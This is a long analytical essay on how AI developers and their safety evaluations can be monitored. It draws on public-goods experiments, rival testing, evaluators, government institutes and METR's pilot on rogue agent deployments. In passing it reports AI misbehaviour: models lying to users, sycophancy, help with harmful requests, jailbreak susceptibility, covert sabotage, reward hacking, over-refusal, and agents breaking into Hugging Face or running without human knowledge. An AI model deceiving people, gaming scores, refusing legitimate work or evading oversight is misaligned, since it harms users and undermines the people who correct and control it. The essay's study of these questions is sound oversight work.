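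A developer may also win customers by exposing a rival, a benefit the other developers don't share. Call this private gain d. Checking is now worth b + d − c, and the chance that nobody checks becomes ((c − d)/b)^(n/(n−1)), as long as d is less than c. With six developers and c at a quarter of b, a private gain of 0.15b cuts the chance that nobody checks from 19% to about 6%. Once d exceeds c, every developer checks. If there is no private gain and an accuser expects to lose as much from retaliation as it spends on the check, the chance that nobody checks rises from 19% to about 44%.

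Competition may therefore produce more monitoring than the simple model predicts. It also rewards exaggerated or poorly founded accusations, and readers of the dispute between Cohere's researchers and LMArena had to allow for this on both sides. Rivals have the most reason to look for breaches that would damage a competitor and be easy to explain to the public, and little reason to look for practices they all share.

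Monitoring for private gain also becomes less attractive as it succeeds. If exposing a breach is worth ten times the cost of a check to a rival, checking is worthwhile only while the rival thinks the chance of a breach is above 10%. Once most developers comply, rivals stop checking, and a developer that realises this can start cheating again. To keep the chance of a breach below 10%, someone has to keep checking even when they expect to find nothing.

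Developers also deal with each other repeatedly, so they could share the work of monitoring. In *The infinitely repeated volunteer's dilemma*, an experiment with pairs of players, those with equal costs mostly took turns volunteering. When costs differed, the low-cost player was more likely to volunteer. Two developers could probably take turns like this, but it may be harder for six. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, studied repeated games in which each player could cooperate or take advantage of the rest. Cooperation fell as the number of players rose, even though they had adjusted the payoffs so that cooperating required the same degree of patience at every group size.

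### Experiments on paying to punish

Once somebody has found a breach, the obstacle is second-order free-riding, which means leaving costly punishment to others. *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* explains that people who do this end up better off than those who punish. The group could punish people who fail to punish, but that is costly too, so people are tempted to leave it to others as well. If everyone cares only about money, nobody pays to punish, everybody foresees this, and so nobody contributes to the shared good in the first place.

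*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) tested this prediction on 112 students in Zurich. Groups of four played ten rounds. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and could put any number of them into a common project, which paid each member 0.4 tokens per token contributed. Each contributed token therefore returned 1.6 tokens to the group but left the contributor 0.6 worse off. These payoffs are close to those in the example of the six developers.

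In half of the rounds, players saw what each of the others had contributed and could then pay to reduce another player's earnings. One punishment point cost the punisher 1 token and took away 10% of the target's earnings for that round. Additional points cost more, with ten costing 30 tokens in total. Some groups stayed together for all ten rounds, while the experimenters reshuffled others after every round so that a punisher would hardly ever benefit from the target's later good behaviour.

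| Average contribution, out of 20 | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled groups, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Reshuffled groups, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Stable groups, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Stable groups, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

The prediction failed badly. In the last round, 82.5% of the players in stable groups contributed everything they had, even though punishing someone then couldn't bring the punisher any future benefit. The further players' contributions fell below the average of the rest of their group, the more heavily the others punished them. Fehr and Gächter attribute this to contributors' strong anger at those who took advantage of them, which potential free-riders expected.

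These results show that second-order free-riding doesn't always destroy cooperation. But we can't tell from the contributions in the table whether the groups ended up with more money, because punishment costs both the punisher and the target money.

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) had earlier studied sanctions in a game about a common-pool resource and concluded, in the subtitle of *Covenants with and without a Sword*, that "Self-Governance Is Possible". The conference version describes three treatments, in which participants could talk, sanction each other, or do both. As Fehr and Gächter describe the experiment, the groups stayed the same, the players didn't know how many rounds were left, and they could build up individual reputations. Players therefore had a selfish reason to punish, because the person they punished might take less of the resource in later rounds. AI developers' situation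 is closer to this than to a game among anonymous strangers.

The Zurich experiments don't test whether people will work to detect a breach, which is usually the hardest part of the problem in AI evaluation. The computer showed Fehr and Gächter's players exactly what everyone had contributed, and Przepiorka and Diekmann's victims knew that they had been robbed and by whom. Players had to pay to punish, but not to find out whom to punish. A developer that suspects contamination has to write fresh questions and run the models on them before it has evidence of a breach. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people will punish a breach once they know about it, but only weak evidence that anyone would do the work of finding one.

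### Who can observe whom

*Network Architecture and Mutual Monitoring in Public Goods Experiments* (Carpenter, Kariv and Schotter, 2010) came closer to the real difficulty by restricting what players could see. The experimenters recruited 264 students in New York and Berkeley and again used groups of four, this time with 25 tokens each and a return of 0.4. Players learned the group's total contribution but could see and punish only the individuals a network linked them to. The experimenters compared eight networks.

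When every player could watch all the others, players contributed 56% of their tokens on average. In a circle, where each player watched only the next, they contributed 60%, so one watcher per player worked as well as three. Contributions fell sharply when the experimenters removed one link from the circle, leaving a line with nobody watching the player at its head. That player contributed 20%. The two in the middle contributed only 27%, although each still watched one person and was watched by one. They presumably reasoned that somebody in the group could now free-ride safely.

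Across all eight networks, players contributed about five tokens more in those whose links connected the whole group. Once the researchers took the other features into account, the number of links made no clear difference. *Monitoring and punishment* (2018) mentions a later experiment in which contributions did rise with the number of opportunities to punish, so additional watchers may help in some settings. Still, the collapse of the circle suggests looking first for a participant whom nobody checks. If only five of six developers submit to outside testing, more than a sixth of the benefit may be lost.

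Another comparison is relevant to arrangements that AI developers have considered. In one network, a single player, the "prison guard", watched the other three and nobody watched the guard. Contributions and earnings were lower than when the player in the middle and the other three could watch each other. However, the guard was also playing for money, so the result is better evidence about putting one competitor in charge than about hiring an outsider.

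Players were also more likely to punish a complete free-rider who couldn't punish them back. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that people who can punish each other hold back for fear of starting a feud. OpenAI and Anthropic could also hold back if they go ahead with their plan to stress-test each other's models, because each would know that the other had its test results.

When many players watched the same person, they punished about as often as when fewer did, but less severely. Carpenter and colleagues think this was because each player had to guess how much the others would punish. Developers that notice the same breach might likewise each respond mildly, assuming the others will add to the pressure.

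Evaluators rarely see a breach as clearly as these students did. Suppose that 10 out of 100 models have trained on a test's questions, and that a comparison with fresh questions flags 80% of those models and 10% of the clean ones. It will flag 8 contaminated models and 9 clean ones, so slightly more than half of the accusations based on it would be wrong. Developers that keep the rules could then expect to be punished anyway, which weakens their reason to keep them. Epoch AI faced a version of this problem when it compared scores on FrontierMath.

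A second check helps considerably. If another tester repeats the comparison with different questions, and the two make their errors independently, both will flag about 6.4 of the guilty models and only 0.9 of the innocent ones. An accusation that both support is right nearly 90% of the time. In the volunteer's dilemma, the second check is wasted, but that is true only when the first one is conclusive. With evidence this noisy, a group needs several monitors, so it is back in the situation of the six developers that each lose 0.7 on every unit they spend.

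### Paying the punisher in advance

Researchers distinguish peer punishment, in which individuals punish offenders themselves, from pool punishment, in which people pay into a fund to have offenders punished. The fund has to be set up before anyone offends, and it costs money even if nobody does, just as a county has to pay its sheriff in a year without crime.

That makes second-order free-riding easier to see, even though it looks like a disadvantage. With a pool, the accounts show who has paid, whereas under peer punishment you find out who is willing to punish only after somebody has broken a rule. The six companies' pledge to hire external auditors has the same advantage, since it will be fairly obvious if one of them has no auditor. But the pledge isn't a pool, because each company hires its own auditor, and it is much harder to see whether an auditor does a thorough job.

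The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi ran an early experiment in Japan in which participants could contribute to a sanctioning system as well as to the shared good. He then repeated it with 48 groups of four in North America and got the same main results. The Americans trusted each other more than the Japanese did, and cooperated more when there was no sanctioning system. But the Americans and Japanese didn't differ in how much they gave to the system, though Yamagishi had predicted they would. So a group whose members trust each other may still be willing to pay for sanctions.

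*An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* directly compares peer and pool punishment. Participants played one game with each, and some groups then played a third in which both were available. In half of the groups, people who contributed but didn't help to punish had to pay the same fine as those who contributed nothing. This usually made peer punishment more expensive for the punishers, because they had more people to punish, whereas under pool punishment a single tax covered it. People preferred the pool. But only eight groups could choose between the two, so the experiment is better evidence that people can run such a fund than that they usually will.

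Theory gives a reason to doubt that anyone will monitor without being assigned to. Sasaki, Uchida and Chen (2015), in *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods*, note that in earlier models with very large populations, pool punishment rarely emerged even when people could opt out of the game, because too many of them left others to fund it. In their own model, it emerged once a matching fund rewarded contributors, including those who contributed to the punishment. A group of six companies is much smaller, and each would notice if another didn't pay. The harder problem for them may be agreeing on what the pool should punish. They could also make payment compulsory, which would remove the choice that these models are about.

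### From students to a handful of companies

Most of these experiments used groups of two to six people, which is about the number of leading AI developers. The settings differ in most other respects, and students may not be typical even of people in general. In *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026) had 2,010 adults, chosen to represent the populations of Britain and the United States, play six short games. In each game another player either took £0.20 from someone or did nothing, and the participant could pay £0.10 to reduce that player's money, usually by £0.30.

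The most common strategy was never to punish. About 43% of the participants didn't pay to punish in any of their 12 decisions, though 72% of these indicated that they would have punished if it had been free. About 13% followed one of two patterns that reduce inequality, and fewer than 2% matched a pattern aimed at deterring the offender or enforcing a norm. However, these were single encounters, so deterrence couldn't benefit the punisher. Also, 41% of the participants fitted none of the patterns exactly. A fairly small number of willing punishers may still have sustained the cooperation in Zurich, but a group of six companies might not include one.

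Companies also decide differently from people. If anger makes students punish, the closest equivalent in a company is perhaps an engineer who is furious about a rival's suspicious score. But before the company accuses anyone, its lawyers and executives are likely to ask what it would gain and whether the rival could find something similar in the company's own records. Anonymity protected the students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment from such retaliation. The students could also cut someone's earnings by pressing a key, whereas a developer that catches another breaking the rules can do little alone except publish the evidence or stop cooperating.

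Some differences favour the companies, which can talk to each other, hire specialists, sign contracts and wait years for a benefit. The amounts at stake are also far larger, but this may make a breach worth more to the developer that commits it as well as making exposure worth more to its competitors. The ratio of c to b determines whether a volunteer comes forward. Nobody has measured that ratio for shared evaluations, so the percentages above illustrate the problem but don't estimate its size.

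Professional evaluators need a separate calculation. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) proposes a general framework in which people, firms and AI agents play a set of linked games, and rules like Ostrom's, including graduated sanctions, change the payoffs. An evaluator can be one of the players. Suppose it has found a breach. If it reports the breach, it loses a contract worth 10. If it hides the breach and the truth comes out, the damage to its reputation is worth 40. An evaluator that cares only about money will report the breach if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 25%. Its decision therefore depends on how likely somebody else is to repeat its work, and that second checker also needs a reason to do so.

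The experiments are also too optimistic as a guide to AI because, in all of them, the people who could contribute, monitor and punish were the people who benefited, but with AI, a danger that a safety test misses can harm outsiders. Suppose a unit spent on looking for such dangers is worth 0.1 to each of six developers and 5 in total to everyone else. That unit is worth 5.6 to society as a whole but only 0.6 to the developers, who spend 1. They would therefore choose not to spend it, even if they trusted each other completely and never free-rode.

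## Choosing who monitors

For dangers to outsiders, and for any breach that the people holding the evidence would rather ignore, somebody has to appoint a monitor. The six main candidates differ, to begin with, in what they can see:

| Candidate | What it can usually see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| The developer itself | Training data, unreleased models, logs | Flaws its own tests don't cover; what other developers do |
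| A rival developer | What any customer can see, plus a little more if the other side relaxes its filters | Training data, unreleased models, a model's private reasoning |
| The operator of the shared resource | Entries, votes, secret questions, scores | How a developer trained its model |
| A specialist evaluator | Many developers' models side by side | Whatever a developer withholds |
| A government institute | Unreleased models that developers submit; secret information about threats | Models that developers don't submit |
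| Employees and the public | Employees see their own team's work; the public sees effects after release | Employees miss much of the rest of the company; the public misses nearly everything before release |

A monitor also needs the skill to interpret what it sees and no strong reason to keep quiet about it.

### The developer itself

A developer can test a model throughout training, long before outsiders get access, and act on a bad result immediately. Such internal monitoring sometimes works. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of an update called GPT-6.1 Astra because, as Fladgate recounts, internal tests had found it good at lying to users. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued the same month that developers already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace. He may be right about failures that would quickly embarrass a developer.

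The incentive is weaker when the harm is slow, hard to trace or falls on someone else. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues point out in *Public vs Private Bodies* that companies with inside access learn the most about a risk but don't always share it, citing oil companies' research on climate change. Developers can also lobby against outside checks. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, criticised OpenAI for trying to weaken or block proposals in Massachusetts and other states that would require outside audits. OpenAI said it was working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, including a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents.

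One partial remedy is to publish the self-assessment with other people's criticism of it. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concludes that there is a very low but not fully negligible risk that Anthropic's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a catastrophe. Anthropic released the report with two reviews, one by colleagues who hadn't written it and one by METR. This is good practice, but a reviewer can spot a weak argument much more easily than a fact the report leaves out.

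### Rival developers: the 2025 exchange

A rival developer has skilled staff, its own tests and a commercial reason to look hard for flaws. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. Each used the other's API, the interface that customers' software uses to access a model, and each switched off some of the external filters that would have blocked the tests. They showed each other the results before publishing them on August 27.

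*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's side of the exchange. One Claude model played difficult users in thousands of simulated conversations, and another scored the replies, almost always without being told which model had written them. The researchers found no model from either company "egregiously misaligned". OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with clearly harmful requests, such as planning a terrorist attack, often after a single request. All the models except o3 were sycophantic to some degree, flattering users or agreeing with them too readily.

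In its parallel report, OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them. They resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions meant to provoke made-up answers, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. These refusals avoided many errors but made the models less useful, and their accuracy was still low when they did answer.

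The exchange left out a great deal. It didn't cover GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released, or o3-pro, which didn't work with Anthropic's tools. Anthropic couldn't use tests that needed access to the models' private reasoning, and neither company tested the finished products, which have additional safeguards. Both companies studied only how models behave, so an exchange of this kind couldn't have revealed that a developer had trained on test questions or entered 27 private versions on a leaderboard.

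Each company's methods also suited its own models. Anthropic ran OpenAI's models in a text-only set-up it had built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of all transcripts. In a test of covert sabotage, the Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's, but Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the gap to differences in effective capability under their set-up, which didn't preserve a model's hidden reasoning between turns. Some of OpenAI's prompts came from people who had been attacking OpenAI's models, so those prompts may have missed weak points peculiar to Claude. Both companies warned against precise comparisons. In a test for dangerous abilities, an unfamiliar set-up could make a rival's model look safer than it is.

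It is hard to say how much either company learned. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic had found generally matched its own research priorities, although some tests, such as those on whistleblowing by models, covered less familiar topics. Anthropic said it had learned about limitations in its models and improved its tools. But it expected closely coordinated exercises to remain a small part of its safety testing because they take so much organising. It thought publishing test materials for anyone to use would scale better.

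On August 1, before the results of the joint tests were out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in a commercial dispute. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic accused OpenAI's technical staff of breaking its terms of service by using Anthropic's coding tool before GPT-5 launched, while OpenAI said the access was for standard benchmarking and safety improvements. According to TechBriefly, OpenAI's Wojciech Zaremba said the dispute was unrelated to the joint tests, and Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini wanted to keep giving OpenAI's safety researchers access. Even so, a rival that tests under ordinary customer terms can lose its access over an unrelated dispute.

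### A second exchange, and Musk's proposal

A year later the two companies discussed a second exchange, as The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* revealed in September 2026. AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic* relayed that the deal would have excluded unreleased models, and that it was unclear whether the companies had finalised it before OpenAI's security incidents. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, described the talks as continuing. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote two days later that the companies had dropped the deal after reaching the contracts stage. Neither company has published results from a second exchange.

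Elon Musk wants to go further and have rivals test models before release. He suggested this in July, with government stepping in only as a last resort (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*), and gave more detail at a conference in September. La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* lists his proposed participants as his own xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies. Each would open its API early so that the others could run their own safety tests. Infobae's *Elon Musk destaca a Anthropic frente a OpenAI* (2026) adds that rivals would warn the public about any serious problem the developer left unfixed, and that the threat of civil or criminal claims would pressure the developer to act on such warnings. Musk said his competitors had not agreed.

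Musk's main argument is that people stop seeing their own mistakes, as writers do when they proofread their own books. The benefit of adding a second tester depends on how much the two testers' misses overlap. Suppose a developer and a rival each miss 30% of serious flaws. If their misses are unrelated, only 9% of flaws escape both. If the rival misses half of the flaws that the developer missed, 15% escape. Musk also worries that developers tune their models to known tests. But he would like companies to make their safety tests open source, according to 李 in *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*. That would help more people take part, but it would also make the tests more alike and easier to train for.

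Developers may fear that a rival will use early access to copy a model by training on its answers. Musk replies that such copying would be visible in the logs. That is plausible for large-scale copying, but a rival could learn something useful about an unreleased model from a few hundred ordinary questions. The number of tests is also a problem. If eight companies each tested the other seven, they would have to run 56 tests, and Anthropic found even one laborious.

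A bigger problem is that a rival gains from delaying a competitor's release whether or not the model is dangerous. Making developers liable for ignored warnings would increase the reward for a false alarm. Rivals that expect to be tested themselves may instead go easy on each other, as players in Carpenter and colleagues' experiment seemed to do when they could punish each other. Musk cites the American film industry's rating system as a precedent, but a board run by the trade association rates the films, not rival studios. That system better supports the case for a common audit body that uses rivals' tests and judges the results itself.

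### The operator of the shared resource

The operator of a leaderboard or secret test set can check every developer in the same way, using records it already has. It needs no special access to look for suspicious scores, and it can respond by removing a model. Nobody else can detect and act on breaches of a test's own rules as easily.

The operator's weakness as a monitor, as at Arena and Epoch AI, is that it depends on the companies it would have to catch. Rather than have someone else take over all the checking, it would be simpler to require operators to disclose who pays them, who has seen which questions and how many private versions each developer has entered, and to let an outsider inspect the records occasionally. This would deal with most of what went wrong at Arena and Epoch AI, but an operator can't confirm from its own records that a developer didn't train on the test questions.

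### A specialist evaluator

A specialist can build expertise across many developers and has no model of its own to promote. Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI models, publishes comparisons that no developer could credibly make about itself and its rivals. One comparison, described in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, measured reward hacking, in which a model exploits a gap in the scoring to get a high score without doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did it 62.8% of the time. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates.

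Gray Swan says it pays for its public assessments itself and controls the conclusions. It also developed 12 other tests jointly with Nvidia. Nvidia's open-weight models were among the worst performers on reward hacking, so the partnership doesn't seem to have gotten the company a good result on that measure.

Public comparisons are mostly limited to models anyone can use. An evaluator needs the developer's cooperation to examine a model more deeply, and may become lenient to keep it. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* notes experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Other business ties to the developer add to the problem. Accenture, whose AI arm Faculty will lead the first evaluation from inside Anthropic, already ran a joint business group with the company, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going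 rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that firms with such ties shouldn't do this work.

Stein and colleagues point out that an auditor chosen by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient, because it wants to be hired again. The same auditor has a reason to do careful work if a public body appoints it. A specialist's independence therefore depends partly on who appoints it, and changing the appointing body may achieve more than searching for unusually principled firms.

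### A government institute

Some tests need information that only a state has. The UK AI Security Institute can use secret information about threats to design its tests. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists four things the institute tests: whether a model could help people cause harm with chemical or biological agents or cyberattacks, how the model affects individuals and society, whether it can act on its own in ways that limit human oversight, and how well its safeguards hold. The institute also said the science was then too immature for it to certify a model as safe.

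The institute planned three tiers of testing, in which a worrying result at one tier leads to the next:

- Quick automated tests, with checking and reporting, take one to two weeks.
- Standard tests add some manual work and attempts to bring out a model's full abilities, and take another one to two weeks.
- The deepest tests use teams of experts, and sometimes trials that compare people working with and without the model. They can take several weeks.

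Kasten told NPR that outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. That is not enough time to run the deepest tests before release, even if early results are worrying.

British law doesn't require developers to submit their models for testing, so the institute can test only those that companies agree to share. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, the institute could not compel it to provide access. Fladgate reports that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has recommended establishing the institute in statute and creating an independent oversight body. A statute would make the institute harder to abolish, but developers could still refuse to share their models unless the law also gave the institute a right of access.

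The American counterpart also began with voluntary access. According to NIST, the US standards agency that houses it, the two institutes ran separate but complementary tests on OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024 and gave OpenAI the findings first. The American institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, long enough for some of the deeper tests.

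The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 Lawfare article, argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which stayed off the market until July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Companies may therefore cooperate with voluntary testing because they fear what the government could do under other laws.

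Outsiders can't judge how well the framework works because the administration showed it privately to industry leaders. The Center for AI Safety reports that Senate Democrats called in early August for a detailed public framework, and that the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative think tank, filed a freedom of information request for the private one. A government that keeps its rules secret can change them for political reasons without the public noticing. This is a serious failing in a monitor whose main advantage is supposed to be its independence from the companies. Publishing the rules, the list of models tested and a short summary of each result would reduce the problem without revealing how to build a weapon.

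Agreements with the leading companies also cannot ensure that all capable models are tested before release, because the makers of the best open-weight models often release them without comparable safety testing. The Center for AI Safety reports the UK institute's finding that these models trail the best closed ones in cyber skills by four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. An institute can examine an open-weight model as soon as it is public, but by then nobody can recall it.

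### Employees and the public

Employees may know about a breach that leaves no trace outside the company, such as an instruction to add test questions to the training data. They can also tell whether the company follows its written safety procedures. But they risk their careers by speaking up, they may owe the company confidentiality, and many of them own shares in it.

Insiders who do speak out often warn about AI in general. La Tercera reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the leading developers of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Such statements can change public opinion, but a monitor can't use them to decide which logs to check.

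Members of the public are less inhibited than employees about reporting what they see, but they have far less information. The researcher who found early traces of OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face and the maintainer who rejected malicious code from a British government test each saw only part of an event whose records were held elsewhere. Employees and the public are therefore better at raising an alarm than at determining whether it is justified. To use what they know, an arrangement needs an office outside the developer that can demand the records and protects the people who report to it.

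### What farmers and foresters show about monitoring by users

The irrigation systems around Valencia in Spain illustrate Ostrom's fourth principle, that monitors are users or answer to them. Farmers there took water in turn. The next farmer in line waited at the ditch and could see at once if a neighbour ran over time. Watching took almost no effort, and the farmer who watched benefited by getting the water on time.

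Later studies support the general idea. *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management* (Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld, 2010) studied 49 groups that managed forests in Ethiopia. It used a game played by 679 members to identify conditional cooperators, who contribute when others do. Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators had forests in better condition, and conditional cooperators spent more time on patrol than free-riders did. The study didn't assign people to groups at random, so a common cause could partly explain both the healthy forests and the cooperative members, though the patrols are a plausible explanation of the link.

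In 2021, Tara Slough and colleagues reported stronger causal evidence in *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*. They coordinated six randomised trials in Brazil, China, Costa Rica, Liberia, Peru and Uganda, covering forests and water supplies. Organisers introduced monitoring by residents in 400 communities and compared them with 347 others. Most of the 400 adopted it and kept it going over about a year. Across the six trials combined, monitoring reduced use of the resource and increased users' knowledge and satisfaction, all by modest amounts. Outsiders can therefore introduce monitoring by users where none existed, but its effects on the resource are likely to be modest.

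AI developers differ from these communities in two ways. A developer can't see what is in a rival's training data, whereas a villager on patrol can see a fresh stump. The villagers also suffer when their own forest disappears, while the harm from an unsafe model can fall mainly on people other than its developer. If logging on a hillside mainly caused floods in a town downstream, a village patrol would still stop thieves, but it would have little reason to stop logging the whole village had agreed on. Monitors who answer to developers would likewise have little reason to ask whether a safety test that suits every developer is too easy.

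### Published rules for choosing

Stein and colleagues looked for a general rule in nine American and European auditing regimes, including those for aircraft, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, medical software, radio devices and company accounts. Governments tended to do more of the auditing themselves where the risks were severe or poorly understood, verification was expensive, the information was sensitive and a few large companies dominated the market. From this the researchers derived three steps:

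1. Decide whether the audit is critical, based mainly on the severity and uncertainty of the risk, the cost of verification and the sensitivity of the information. If it is, the auditor should be a public body or somebody a public body appoints.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access to do the work, or could build them efficiently. A large volume of routine audits favours private firms.
3. Choose the type of auditor whose independence and resources fit the answers.

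Different parties can develop an audit's method, collect the evidence and judge it. At nuclear plants, for example, public bodies and the operators' own staff both collect evidence on cybersecurity, but only public bodies judge it.

For AI, they recommend that governments be directly involved in testing for critical risks when the tests require access to a model's internals or to sensitive information. Private auditors under public oversight could handle company governance audits, most security audits and standard benchmarks. They estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States would need hundreds of auditing staff.

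The rule describes what governments have tended to do. The study covered only nine cases and didn't measure whether the regimes worked, so it can't show that matching the auditor to the risk produces better audits. The reasoning is still sensible, since mistakes matter most where the harm is severe and hard to verify.

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) focuses on who should write the tests. It considers the government, the government with contractors, third parties working on grants, and AI companies. It applies nine criteria in a two-step sorting process to identify test developers who are both capable and suitable. A capable developer may not be suitable. For example, an AI company may know best how to get the most out of its own model, but it has a conflict of interest when it writes the test that the model must pass. The researchers also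 note that the line between developing a test and running it is sometimes blurred, so a company that only supplies the questions may still influence the result.

### Contamination and biological weapons

Applied to two of the things a monitor might look for, these rules lead to different choices:

| Question | Training on secret test questions | A model's ability to help make biological weapons |
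|---|---|---|
| Who is hurt if the monitor misses it? | Mainly rivals and readers of the ranking | Mainly people outside the industry |
| How standard is the check? | Fairly standard, though noisy | Unsettled; may need experts and trials with people |
| What access does it need? | Ordinary access to the model | The model with safeguards off, possibly its internals |
| How sensitive are the results? | Slightly, because they could expose questions | Very, because they could guide an attacker |
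| How many checks? | Every ranked model, after every major update | A few of the most capable models |

Contamination checks are routine and numerous, and a mistake in one is unlikely to kill anyone. The operator of the test set should run them because it already has the secret questions and the scores. A specialist with different questions should repeat a check before anyone makes an accusation, since relying on a single noisy comparison can lead to accusations against too many innocent developers. Rivals can report suspicious scores, but they shouldn't write the questions or decide the case. Government staff would add little and have more urgent work.

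For biological weapons, the public institute, or experts it appoints and clears to see secret material, would be the better choice to design the test and judge the result. The developer should help run the test, because an outsider may use an unfamiliar model badly and underestimate what it can do, as the 2025 exchange suggested. A rival could try to bring out abilities that the institute and the developer had missed, if the developer trusts it with an unreleased model. None of them should publish details that would help an attacker, but the public needs to know that the test took place and who judged it.

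The operator could start the contamination check immediately, because it requires only the access that any customer has. For the biological test, the developer must first provide the model with its safeguards off, and developers in Britain are still free to refuse.

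## The terms of access and publication

A developer that agrees to give an evaluator a model with its safeguards off will still attach conditions. A contract, usually private, sets what the evaluator may look at, which employees it may question, who can cut or block its report, and whether the developer can withdraw partway through. Evaluators also want protection from retaliation over unwelcome findings. In 2026 developers and evaluators worked out these clauses mostly from scratch, and METR's rights differed considerably from one project to the next.

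### What an evaluator may see

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't spell out what that means in practice. Proposals for filling the gap distinguish three levels:

- **Black-box access:** the evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers, and learns little about how the developer built the model.
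- **Grey-box access:** the evaluator also sees some of what lies behind an answer, such as the model's unedited reasoning, and gets a good deal of documentation.
- **White-box access:** the evaluator can inspect the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its internal activity, and gets comprehensive documentation.

Deeper access reduces the risk of both underestimating and overestimating a model's abilities. With black-box access, an evaluator may miss a dangerous ability because the model refused to show it. The evaluator may also credit the model with an ability it lacks, for example because nobody could see that the model had found the answer in a leaked file.

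These levels suit tests of a single model. To judge how a developer uses and supervises its models, an evaluator also needs training records, logs and conversations with staff, and enough of this material to find rare problems. For example, if a model does something seriously wrong in one of every 10,000 transcripts, an evaluator that reads 1,000 transcripts chosen at random has about a 10% chance of finding at least one case. Reading 30,000 raises the chance to about 95%. Both figures assume random selection, so they don't hold if the developer picks the transcripts.

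Reuters reports that when METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six there over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. According to Mother Jones, there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

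An evaluator can also learn a lot from a developer's private documents. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it considered a figure above two plausible. METR, which had the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone with only the public version would have had little basis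 for raising this possibility.

### METR's pilot with four competitors

The fullest example of one evaluator serving several developers is a pilot that METR ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covering February 16 to March 16, 2026. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the process:

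1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote a public report on the industry as a whole and sent the companies a draft one week before the planned publication date.

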